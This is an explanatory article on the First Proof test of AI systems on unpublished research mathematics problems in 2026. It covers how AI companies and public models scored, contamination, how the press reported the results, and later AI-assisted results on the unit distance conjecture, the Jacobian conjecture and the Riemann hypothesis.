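# How the press and mathematicians reacted to the first First Proof results

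## What First Proof asked and what the first round found

First Proof is a project by mathematicians that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. In its first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own work, gave anyone about a week to try them, and then released their answers. They did not grade the attempts, leaving newspapers, magazines, AI companies and other mathematicians to score them. Those scores range from two problems solved to eight, depending on which AI systems were counted and when.

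### Why the organizers wanted their own test

The eleven organizers are Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia, Martin Hairer of EPFL and Imperial, Joe Kileel and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, Tamara Kolda of MathSci.ai, Paul Nelson of Aarhus, Daniel Spielman of Yale, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Shmuel Weinberger of Chicago and Lauren Williams of Harvard. Hairer won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2014. The group first met in early December 2025.

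By then AI companies had several mathematical results to show. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-level score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and AI later solved several of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Howlett (2026) described weaknesses in this record in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, written for Scientific American. Olympiad problems are not research questions. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini, also tend to find forgotten proofs and present them as new, and one proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a misdescribed search result. Spielman objected that nearly all the papers on LLMs in mathematics come from the companies that make the models, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

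The existing tests did not settle the matter either. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the paper that launched the project, compared the project with FrontierMath, a large set of unpublished problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. Every FrontierMath answer is a whole number or a formula, so that a computer can mark it. First Proof's organizers wanted proofs, which for now a human expert has to read. They took no funding for the first round, and none of them worked or consulted for an AI company while it ran.

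### The problems and the rules

Most of the ten problems are lemmas, smaller theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result and seldom publish on their own. Problem 6, from Spielman, is an example. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. Each point is assigned a number, and the squared differences between the two ends of every edge are added up. A group of points is ε-light if, whatever the numbers, the edges inside the group account for at most a fraction ε of that total. Spielman asked whether there is a constant c greater than zero such that every graph with n points contains, for every ε between 0 and 1, an ε-light group of at least cεn points. The answer is yes or no, but a solution must prove it.

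To choose the ten, the organizers tried about twenty questions on publicly available models. They kept a question only if the trials did not turn up an existing answer they had missed, and only if the human proof ran to roughly five pages or less. They set the page limit to accommodate the models of the day, and acknowledged that it left many of the problems too small to publish alone. Their criteria did not exclude a question because a model could answer it, since they wanted to find the limit of what the models could do.

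They also tested only the last stage of research, proving the answer to a question somebody has already framed. The experiment did not cover choosing the question or inventing the concepts needed to ask it.

The organizers posted the questions openly and their own proofs in encrypted form, so the proofs were on record but unreadable until the deadline. Anyone could enter with any system, and the AI could search the web. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the project's FAQ, which set the terms for an autonomous solution. The AI had to produce a proof that met the standards of the published literature, with precise citations, and without human input for any mathematical idea or for isolating the core of the problem.

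The rules left room for argument. Feng and colleagues, who ran Google DeepMind's entry, considered what happens if a human reader asks the AI to spell out a technical step, as referees often ask human authors to do. They thought the longer proof might still count as autonomous if the transcript was public and the question contained no mathematics. They also wondered whether an expert could pick the best of many attempts. The rules did not seem to forbid this, although it could give an entrant a huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. The organizers neither enforced rules nor graded solutions in the first round, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), their June report on the next round.

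### How the public models did

On 4 and 5 February, just before the release, the organizers gave the problems to the public models ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one of which included an instruction not to search the web, and did not coach the models towards better answers. Each problem's contributor then commented on the best attempt. The models solved only problems 9 and 10 correctly.

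Comments published by Abouzaid and colleagues show that the models came much closer to solving some of the other eight problems than others. On problem 8, in symplectic geometry, the models found the right local construction but made errors in gluing the pieces together. Abouzaid thought these errors could be fixed with long computations. On problem 5, they stated essentially the right theorem and followed the same outline as the human proof, but details were missing or garbled. Other runs on that problem cited nonexistent lemmas and, in one case, a nonexistent paper.

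Some attempts answered an easier question. In problem 3, Williams asked for a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state, that settles into a particular distribution. The chain's rules could not use the polynomials that define the distribution. The models used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that produces a chain for any distribution by building the distribution's formula into the rules. In problem 2, Nelson asked for a single object that works in every case, but some attempts constructed a separate object for each case, which is an easier problem with a well-known solution.

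The other attempts were further from correct. For problem 6, Gemini's purported proof became vague at the conclusion, and ChatGPT gave no proof, only a correct upper bound of 1/2 on the constant. The proofs for problem 7 relied on a false lemma, to which a simple shift of the number line is a counterexample. Srivastava found one attempt at the general case of problem 4 and concluded that its strategy could not work.

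### When each result became public

What a commentator could have known about the round changed several times within two weeks. The times below are Pacific.

- 5 February: the organizers posted the ten problems and the encrypted proofs. Their paper included the remark that the best public models, given one shot, "struggle to answer many of our questions", but no score.
- 9 February: Howlett's article introduced the test to a general readership.
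- 13 February, 11:07 p.m.: Google DeepMind e-mailed its solutions privately to the organizers.
- 13 February, 11:59 p.m.: the deadline passed. The organizers released their proofs, along with their comments on the public models' attempts.
- 14 February, 12:00 a.m.: OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. The same day, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* carried the organizers' count of two for the public models, and noted that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of OpenAI's six.
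- 18 February, 9:27 a.m.: Google DeepMind made its solutions public, and Abouzaid confirmed that they had existed before the deadline.
- 20 February: in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company withdrew its claim to problem 2 and stood by five others.
- 24 February: Feng and colleagues posted their paper, with a tally of expert opinions on each solution.
- 14 March: the organizers announced a second round.
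- 17 March: they reissued their original paper with the proofs and comments attached.

Anyone who wrote before 14 February therefore had no results except the organizers' remark about public models. For the next four days, the only public counts of solved problems were the organizers' two and OpenAI's disputed six, and Google had published nothing. Writers could not compare the two companies' considered claims until 20 February.

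The timing around midnight on the 13th also matters because a proof finished after the organizers released their proofs could have drawn on those. DeepMind's e-mail came 52 minutes before the deadline. OpenAI posted one minute after the deadline, too soon for anyone to have rewritten ten proofs, and its *First Proof* (2026) is dated 13 February.

### Who solved which problem

OpenAI used an unreleased internal model with what it called limited human supervision, which included some suggestions about which strategies to retry. Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes and checks proofs over many steps, and reported no human intervention in producing the proofs. Aletheia's score is based on the better of two runs on each problem.

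| Problem | Subject | Contributor | Public models, organizers' tests | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Hairer | – | – | no solution offered |
| 2 | Representation theory | Nelson | – | claimed, then withdrawn | solved |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Williams | – | – | no solution offered |
| 4 | Inequality for real-rooted polynomials | Srivastava | – | solved | no solution offered |
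| 5 | Algebraic topology | Blumberg | – | solved | solved |
| 6 | Spectral graph theory | Spielman | – | solved | no solution offered |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Weinberger | – | – | solved |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Abouzaid | – | – | solved, by 5 of 7 experts' votes |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Kileel | solved | solved | solved |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Kolda | solved | solved | solved |
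| Total | | | 2 | 5 | 6 |

All the grades in this table are unofficial. The organizers judged the public models' attempts on their own problems. OpenAI relied on feedback from experts and on public discussion, and claimed at most "a high chance of being correct". DeepMind asked at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, about each solution. Other mathematicians argued over the proofs on Zulip, an online message board. When the organizers later compared the two rounds, Abouzaid and colleagues described the correctness of the first-round solutions as a matter of "informal community consensus" and the autonomy of the AI systems as "not verified".

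Problem 8 is the least certain of the results credited to Aletheia. According to Feng and colleagues, none of the seven experts reported an error in the proof. They disagreed over whether its less detailed steps needed only the minor revisions a journal would ask for, and two called the proof incomplete. If only unanimous verdicts count, Aletheia solved five problems.

The two companies' lists share only problems 5, 9 and 10. OpenAI's list also includes 4 and 6, and Aletheia's includes 2, 7 and 8. Between them, the companies solved eight problems, and neither solved 1 or 3. Williams was surprised that each system had solved several problems that the other had not, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported after the announcement of the second round.

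So four different headlines about the same round are defensible. "AI solved two of ten" is true of the public models in the organizers' own tests. "Five" is OpenAI's revised count, "six" is Aletheia's, and "eight" is the combined figure, which no single system reached. During the test week, amateurs and professionals also linked public models into scaffolds, in which several models check one another's work. According to the same Scientific American article, this solved one more problem, bringing the public total to three. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* puts the collective figure at "at least six".

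The number six needs the most care because it can refer to different sets of problems. On 14 February it meant the six in OpenAI's first claim, which evidently included problem 2. From 18 February it could also mean Aletheia's six, which include problem 2 among the secure results and exclude problems 4 and 6. The Harvard figure is a cautious minimum for all the systems combined.

The AI subscriptions available to mathematicians that week could solve two or three of the problems. AI technology as a whole could solve eight, if one accepts OpenAI's looser handling of human involvement and the majority vote on problem 8. A single system working alone solved six at best, and that figure relies on DeepMind's own account of how it ran the test.

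### Contamination

The design depended on the answers being absent from anything an AI could have read. The organizers turned off data sharing when they tested their questions, though they knew that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty. The known contamination came instead from the organizers' own earlier work.

Problem 1 concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields from quantum field theory. Hairer asked whether adding a fixed smooth function to every field leaves the same events with probability zero. It does not. Hairer had earlier posted a note on a personal homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. ChatGPT found the note, quoted it, and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. In other attempts, the model started from a false premise and reached the opposite answer. Neither the public models nor the two companies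 have credit for problem 1, so the leak did not raise any scores.

Earlier work may have helped with problem 9. Scientific American wrote on 14 February that a nearly identical proof already existed. Kileel was a little milder in the organizers' comments, writing that the problem is the fourth-order version of a theorem that Kileel and two co-authors published for the third-order case in 2024, so a model that found and understood that paper would have a "warm-start". The best public answer came from the prompt that discouraged web search, and its proof differs from Kileel's. That makes direct copying unlikely, but it does not rule out that the 2024 paper was in the model's training data.

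Problem 10 also had a precursor, though accounts of the contamination usually leave it out. Kolda had asked for an efficient method of solving a very large system of equations, and the best public answer gave a faster method than Kolda's own. Kolda then found through a search that the main idea was already in an earlier paper, which the model had not cited.

Both of the public models' successes were thus on problems with closely related published work. Without problem 9, the scores are one for the public models, four for OpenAI, five for Aletheia and seven combined. Without problem 10 as well, they are zero, three, four and six. The second count is probably too harsh, because mathematicians routinely build on published work, the organizers deliberately allowed web search, and Blumberg's human proof of problem 5 follows the outline of an earlier paper. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent,"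 Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who was not an organizer, told Scientific American.

The companies' scores hold up better under this treatment because most of their additional problems have no such precursor on record. The clearest case is Problem 7, which Weinberger had listed as open in a 2023 book. The solution he later found with Cappell and Yan stayed unpublished until the night of the deadline, when the organizers had already received Aletheia's proof.

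## The New York Times interview, published before the answers

Siobhan Roberts's interview with Abouzaid, Williams, Kolda and Hairer ran in The New York Times (2026) on Saturday 7 February, two days after the organizers posted the ten problems and six days before they released the answers. The article relied on what the four had noticed in preliminary tests on ChatGPT and Gemini. Their count of two problems out of ten came out a week after the article.

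The article also explains why the organizers wanted their own test. The Star's shortened reprint, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, reports that mathematicians sometimes earn about $5,000 for each problem they write to test AI. Abouzaid had turned down an invitation to do this in April 2025, preferring a "broader, independent and public effort". The organizers also hoped to counter the story that AI has "solved" mathematics, which they feared would scare off students and discourage funders. They were open about this interest in a sober result, but they do not seem to have chosen problems to produce one. Abouzaid told Roberts that they avoided questions requiring visual reasoning, at which the models are notoriously bad, and that an adversarial test would have included a picture.

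The article's summary line is harsher than its text. In it, the Times wrote that large language models struggle with research-level questions and added, "It takes a human to assess just how poorly they perform." The organizers' remark was narrower, about public models given one attempt. They wanted human graders because a question can have several valid proofs, but the Times called the models' performance poor before anyone had published a grade.

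The text of the article kept the organizers' qualifications. Roberts also explained that the project's name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage when a baker lets the whole batch of dough ferment before shaping it into loaves. Readers who got that far learned that the February problems were a trial run and that a more structured round would follow in a few months.

### The student's letter

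The article opens with an e-mail that a high-school student had sent Hairer a few weeks earlier. The student hoped to become a mathematician but feared that the models would soon "render us useless", and asked whether mathematics would not lose some of its magic if a machine were much better than people at solving problems. Hairer answered that many fields faced the same worry, but that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'". Hairer said that LLMs had become good at made-up problems, but had not seen "any plausible example of an LLM coming up with a genuinely new idea".

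The computer scientist Lance Fortnow received what appears to be the same letter and published a longer version on 12 February in Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026). In it, the writer accepts that AI will not take away the pleasure of understanding, but fears losing the struggle with hard questions, "perhaps the most fascinating part of doing research". Hairer's reply, as Roberts quoted it, addresses whether mathematicians will still be needed, not this fear. Hairer argues from what LLMs had not done so far.

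Fortnow did not disagree with Hairer about the present, but warned that "the state of the art can quickly change". A few months earlier, Fortnow would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem, but that was no longer true. Fortnow advised the student to embrace mathematics research and be ready to pivot.

That warning has proved more accurate than the reassurance. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues reported that an AI system had solved a second-round problem on stochastic partial differential equations, the subject for which Hairer won the Fields Medal. The system's approach differed from that of the human proof and impressed the referees. A new argument falls short of a new concept, so this result alone would not refute Hairer.

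The later results are harder to dismiss. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was widely regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not.

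Their argument is reassuring about understanding, which the letter-writer never expected to lose, but less so about the struggle or about jobs. Hairer's remark holds as a report of what he had seen by early 2026, but a high-school student needed a forecast for the next forty years. Within ten months, "safe" looked much too confident.

### Why the test covers only one part of research

Hairer was talking about new ideas and concepts, which First Proof was not designed to measure. Williams explained this choice with a loose analogy to experimental science, where researchers come up with a big question, design an experiment to answer it, then run it and analyse the results. Mathematicians likewise come up with a big question that they hope will guide their field. They develop a framework for answering it, which involves dividing it into smaller, more tractable questions. Then they solve those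 and prove the solutions correct.

Williams called all three parts essential. First Proof tests only whether a model can solve smaller questions because that is "the most measurable" part. The organizers can check whether a model's answer to a small, well-defined question is right, but a big question or a framework that it came up with would be much harder to evaluate.

Abouzaid and colleagues gave an example in their February paper of how much this leaves out. Before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional spaces, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to explain how they change. Abouzaid added in the interview that mathematicians tend to value a solution for the questions it raises, and can even be disappointed when the answer to a conjecture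 leaves nothing further to ask. First Proof counts a solution as correct whether or not it raises new questions.

The organizers wrote that it takes significant effort just to identify lemmas like theirs as crucial steps in a larger work. A mathematician had done that before any AI saw the problems, so an AI that solved all ten would have shown that it can finish work somebody else has set up. A low score would also be weak evidence about the AI's imagination.

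The organizers have informed opinions about creativity, but their ten problems could not test those opinions, and some people who passed the interview on lost sight of this. heise online's *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?* presented the experiment to German readers as a test of mathematical "creativity" and called the preliminary result sobering. EPFL's *Professor Martin Hairer on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Research*, an announcement from the centre that Hairer directs, recommended the article for its insights into "the enduring role of human creativity", among other things.

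Building a framework and solving a problem inside it are also harder to separate than Williams's analogy suggests. Problem 5 asked for the definition of a mathematical object, called a slice filtration, before a theorem about it, and problem 10 asked for the design of a method. The public models' best attempts did well on both the definition and the design. They had closely related earlier papers to guide them, so this is weak evidence of inventiveness, though it is some evidence of skill beyond the final proof. The organizers wrote in June that they still had no concrete proposal for testing the larger job of producing conjectures, definitions and frameworks.

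### The failures the organizers described

Williams recalled that in a test on problem 3, about Markov chains, the model "went into an infinite loop", giving a final solution, then an objection to it, then changes and another final solution. Another response answered a closely related but different question. This was probably the substitution that Williams later described in the comments on the first round, in which the models replaced the problem's polynomials with better-known related ones. Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published the answer to that version.

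Kolda's early results on problem 10 were "disappointing". The AI seemed confused about the problem and inconsistently ignored key information in parts of its answer. Kolda revised the problem statement, added more explicit instructions to give the AI a better chance, and was waiting for the final test results.

In the organizers' runs of 4 and 5 February, the public models solved two problems, including problem 10. Kolda later wrote in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that ChatGPT and Gemini had both succeeded, and that the search for an earlier source began only because their answers were similar. The models had therefore already solved the revised problem when Times readers learned of the confused answers on 7 February.

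It is unclear why the result changed. The new wording may have fixed a fault in the question that partly caused the first failure. A newer model may also have helped, since the organizers switched from GPT-5.1 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro during their weeks of trials, and Kolda did not tell Roberts which one had failed at first.

Anecdotes like these are good evidence that a kind of failure occurs, but not of how often. Neither Williams nor Kolda said how many runs there were, and people tend to remember the strangest ones. Readers also could not check the accounts, because the organizers withheld their comments on the models' attempts until the deadline. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, but after a bad answer, another attempt might still succeed.

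The organizers had not coached the models because they wanted to keep to a clear protocol, but they wrote that they expected they could get better answers by interacting with them. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos described interacting with models this way during the test week. Their models, too, kept presenting incomplete proofs as complete. They told a stuck model to brainstorm and have several agents try different approaches. When a model presented a proof as finished, they told it to audit the proof ruthlessly and had a second model check the rewrite.

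In this way they reported AI solutions to two problems, Williams's and Kolda's, though both were still under audit when they wrote. They called it "short-sighted" to conclude from one failed prompt that AI cannot do research mathematics. Their results count against the broader reading suggested by the Times's summary line, but do not contradict Williams, who was describing what a model did in a particular test.

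Hairer criticized the models more generally for giving "a lot of details on the things that were easy" and very little at the crux of the argument. Hairer compared the result to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows where to start and where to end up but not how to get there, and who eventually writes "and therefore" and prays. In an extreme case, ChatGPT's answer to problem 1 relied on Hairer's own sketch instead of giving a proof.

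This observation has the best support of the three. In the second round, about thirty expert referees reviewed thirty-nine AI solutions without knowing which system had written them. Abouzaid and colleagues reported the same pattern as a recurring theme in the reviews, with solutions giving meticulous detail on routine parts and passing quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" without justification, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. The second round used new problems and more recent systems, so the pattern Hairer noticed was not just a quirk of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

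According to heise online, Hairer was also impressed by how confidently and correctly the models could string together known arguments and the calculations between them. The version in The Star omits that remark, so its readers got a more negative picture. The praise is consistent with the criticism, because a model can fill pages with known arguments and still fail at the step that no earlier paper supplies. Its fluency makes that gap harder for a reader to find. Hairer found it "intellectually painful" to check answers that all display absolute confidence, and he most wanted a model that could be trusted.

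### "Putting A.I. to the Test" or "Trying to Educate A.I."

The mathematician Michael Harris, who published Kolda's essay in an online newsletter, was glad to see the press cover a project on mathematics and AI that the industry had not sponsored. But his first Google searches for the Times article turned up the title "These Mathematicians Are Trying to Educate A.I." Stanford University's *Professor Mohammed Abouzaid featured in New York Times Article* gives the published title, "These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test". Harris reported in late February that the "Educate" version was still circulating, and he blamed "some incorrigible editor who completely missed the point".

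The complaint is fair, because the organizers wanted to find out what the models could do, not make them better. They had even taken precautions so that the models would not learn from their proofs. The word "educate" also makes independent examiners sound like helpers of the AI companies, though Abouzaid had turned down a paid invitation so that he could work outside that arrangement. "Educate" fits only what could happen after the problems and proofs became public. Any developer could then train a model on them, and the organizers had to find ten new problems for the next round.

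## The Harvard Gazette and "humans still rule"

The Harvard Gazette, the official news site of Williams's university, ran the headline *When you do the math, humans still rule*, which was bolder than the Times's. The subheading referred to an "international effort to challenge notions of AI supremacy".

The article appeared sometime between 5 and 13 February 2026. The Gazette wrote that the organizers had unveiled the problems on 5 February and "will reveal the solutions on Feb. 13", so the headline cannot be a verdict on the first round. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had released a solution when the article was published, and their systems later solved eight of the ten problems between them.

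Abouzaid told the Gazette's reporter that the models had solved two of the ten problems in preliminary tests, a result the Times did not have. The Gazette published this count from the organizers before the deadline and before the Scientific American article of 14 February. It was the only score available to anyone writing that week.

The headline is easy to mistake for the outcome, especially without the full article. The Harvard Mathematics Department reposted only the headline and opening paragraphs, but the Gazette gives the date of the reveal and Abouzaid's count later in the article. Similarly, on 16 February, two days after OpenAI posted its attempts, a blogger summarized the Times interview under the title *Three mathematicians are not impressed with the ability of AI* (2026).

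First Proof could not have shown that humans rule, whatever the AI systems scored. The organizers chose only problems they had already solved, which guaranteed a human score of ten out of ten. Nobody gave a mathematician ten unfamiliar questions from nine or ten fields and a week to answer them. Few people, if any, would have matched Aletheia's score of six under those conditions.

The Gazette has not consistently taken the headline's view either. In July 2025 it ran *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz*, in which the applied mathematician Michael Brenner described models acing the hardest problems in a graduate course they had struggled with in 2023. Williams said in an April 2026 interview for Society for Science's *Conversations with Maya* that the organizers started First Proof partly because media coverage of AI and mathematics is "so extreme". She meant articles claiming that AI would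 solve mathematics, but "humans still rule" is extreme in the other direction.

### What Williams said AI could and could not do

None of the mathematicians quoted in the article used the words "rule" or "supremacy". Williams called the boundary between human and artificial ability "a tricky question" because AI keeps improving. She said that, "at least at the moment", AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" or at solving problems far from those already solved. She said it could mimic earlier work and combine known results to reach a statement that follows from them, and that it was "excellent" at anything algorithmic.

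Her examples of failure came from her own use of the tools. When she asked about subjects she knew little about, the answers generally seemed helpful, but closer to her expertise she began to see mistakes. On questions near her current work, a model would sometimes attribute the answer to a paper she had never written, and she could tell the reference was false only because it named her as an author.

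A model's answer may look better in an unfamiliar field because the model is better there or because the reader cannot find the errors. First Proof dealt with this by having each problem's contributor judge the attempts on it.

Williams also said that AI sometimes replaced her question with one that the existing literature could answer. The public models' attempts at the ten problems included both invented references and altered questions.

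Her claim about creative leaps is harder to check because "not so good" sets no threshold. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, later showed what such a claim needs to specify. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he stated the case for AI as the deliberately loose claim that some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Tao wrote that most of the public debate is about which versions of this claim are true. Williams specified the time and, roughly, the kind of task, but the headline included none of these details, so almost any result would fit it.

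### Abouzaid on the companies, Hairer on replacement

Abouzaid started First Proof because many celebrated demonstrations of AI in mathematics "did not really reflect my experience as a mathematician". He told the Gazette that technology companies concentrate on results they can measure automatically and at scale. The companies often recast research questions into forms that current systems can answer, which may not be the forms a mathematician would choose. The people doing much of this research also had a stake in the outcome.

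That was a fair description of tests like FrontierMath, whose answers have to be numbers or formulas. It fits later results less well, because the companies' models settled famous questions exactly as mathematicians had posed them. The point about vested interests holds up better, because companies can still choose which successes to announce.

Hairer made the strongest statements in the article. He wanted to "push back a bit" on the story that mathematics had been solved because an LLM did well on Olympiad problems. He said that "as of now" the idea of AI replacing mathematicians was "complete nonsense in my opinion". He allowed that this might change, but found it hard to believe that "the type of models we're seeing at the moment" would suddenly start producing "genuinely new insights".

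The remark about replacement is a judgment about the present, and it was reasonable in February 2026, when public models could prove two of ten lemmas that mathematicians had picked out for them. The remark about insights is a hedged forecast that depends on what counts as the same type of model. It is meaningful only if Hairer meant LLMs in general, including their successors, because GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think themselves were never going to change much.

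### What the Gazette left out or overstated

The only Olympiad result in the article is Google DeepMind's silver-medal score from 2024. By February 2026 that score was about a year and a half old, and AI systems had reached gold level in 2025. Omitting the gold results does not weaken the organizers' argument, because their objection to Olympiad problems applies equally to gold and silver medals. But it hides how fast AI was improving, which is what a reader most needs to know to judge how long "at least at the moment" might last. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described a very different mood, in which shock at the power of AI had turned by the start of the year into "something more like wonder".

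The Gazette also quoted the organizers' main finding, that the best public systems "struggle to answer many of our questions", but cut the condition that each system had one attempt. It wrote that experts would compare the AI proofs with the human ones, which sounds like a planned assessment, although the organizers had specified no formal grading scheme.

The Gazette makes a more serious overstatement about the three parts of research. According to the article, asking a good question and developing a framework for it "remain beyond the reach of AI", and the organizers therefore tested only the third part, finding the solution. The article quotes no one saying this. Williams told the Times that they tested solutions because solutions are the easiest part to measure. Abouzaid and colleagues called their choice "a first step", said it was essential to evaluate AI on the other two parts, and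 planned to explore ways of doing so.

The Gazette thus treated an ability that First Proof had not tested as one that AI lacked, though it may have been right about the models of the time.

### The unit distance conjecture

The first serious challenge to Hairer's forecast came on 20 May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid so that one unit is a distance that occurs in many directions, which gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant.

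The extra term in that exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement, and most experts believed him. For infinitely many values of n, OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and published a shorter version with their reflections. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems. A mathematician generalizing Erdős would naturally pick one such system and bring in more and more primes.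 The model instead kept the primes fixed and let the degree of the system, roughly its number of dimensions, grow without limit.

Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thought this was a creative leap. He wrote that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". Sawin's account of the mathematics supports him. Any single number system gives Erdős's old bound, so the obvious calculation contains no hint that a sequence of ever larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, which he considered "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out.

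Other contributors were more reserved. Thomas Bloom was slightly less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and a little less again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own construction. The counterexample introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that if anyone had thought to assemble a team with the nine authors' expertise to look for a counterexample, it would have found one in a similar time.

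Wood's claim is plausible but hard to test, and it involves conceding a good deal. Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem. The difficulty lay partly in doubting Erdős and partly in guessing that algebraic number theory was the place to look. The model did both without being told to. In most of its published reasoning, it looked for a counterexample rather than a proof.

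Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gave the most careful argument for caution. He first misunderstood the news as a proof of the conjecture, and spent an evening thinking that it might be "all over for mathematicians very soon". He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

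Gowers then suggested a way to make the difference precise. The difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of the shortest set of hints that would let a stuck expert work out the rest, adjusted for how surprising each hint is. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem of Erdős, which involved several surprising ideas, would need a longer one.

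By this measure the model had shown real but limited insight, but Gowers bet that progress was "not about to reach a plateau". He would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's leading journals.

Williams's February remarks hold up better after this result than Hairer's. She spoke only about that moment, and the model was not yet public. Much of the proof also combines known results, which she had said AI was good at. But the result makes her contrast between combining and leaping less useful, because the leap here was deciding which known results to combine.

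Hairer's forecast is now hard to defend. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor scaffolded to search for proofs, so it was the type of model he had in mind. If Shankar is right about the ideas, the forecast was proved wrong in about three months.

Wood's warning about the evidence applies here too, and it recalls Abouzaid's complaint about vested interests. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and publicized this one. Wood pointed out that such successes come without a record of all the incorrect proofs AI has produced. The missing record matters more for estimating how reliable the models are than for judging Hairer's forecast, which a single new insight would contradict.

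### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

In July a counterexample disproved another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture from 1884. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to a new point. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

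On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduced the post. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) to (2, 6, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm by hand that the two points have the same image. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample by computer. They record that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable, an AI model, with work leading to the map.

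Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the map is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. That weakens the idea that a machine simply got lucky. Still, the result was another counterexample. In an August update to *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), Gowers was looking for an explanation of why the most notable results from LLMs tended to be examples or counterexamples.

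The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November broke that pattern. Gowers had worried in May about this sort of result, a proof that had eluded mathematicians for generations. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem and steered Claude towards a setting where two ideas might be combined. Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A day after the announcement, the proof was endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the proof-checking software and its library of mathematics.

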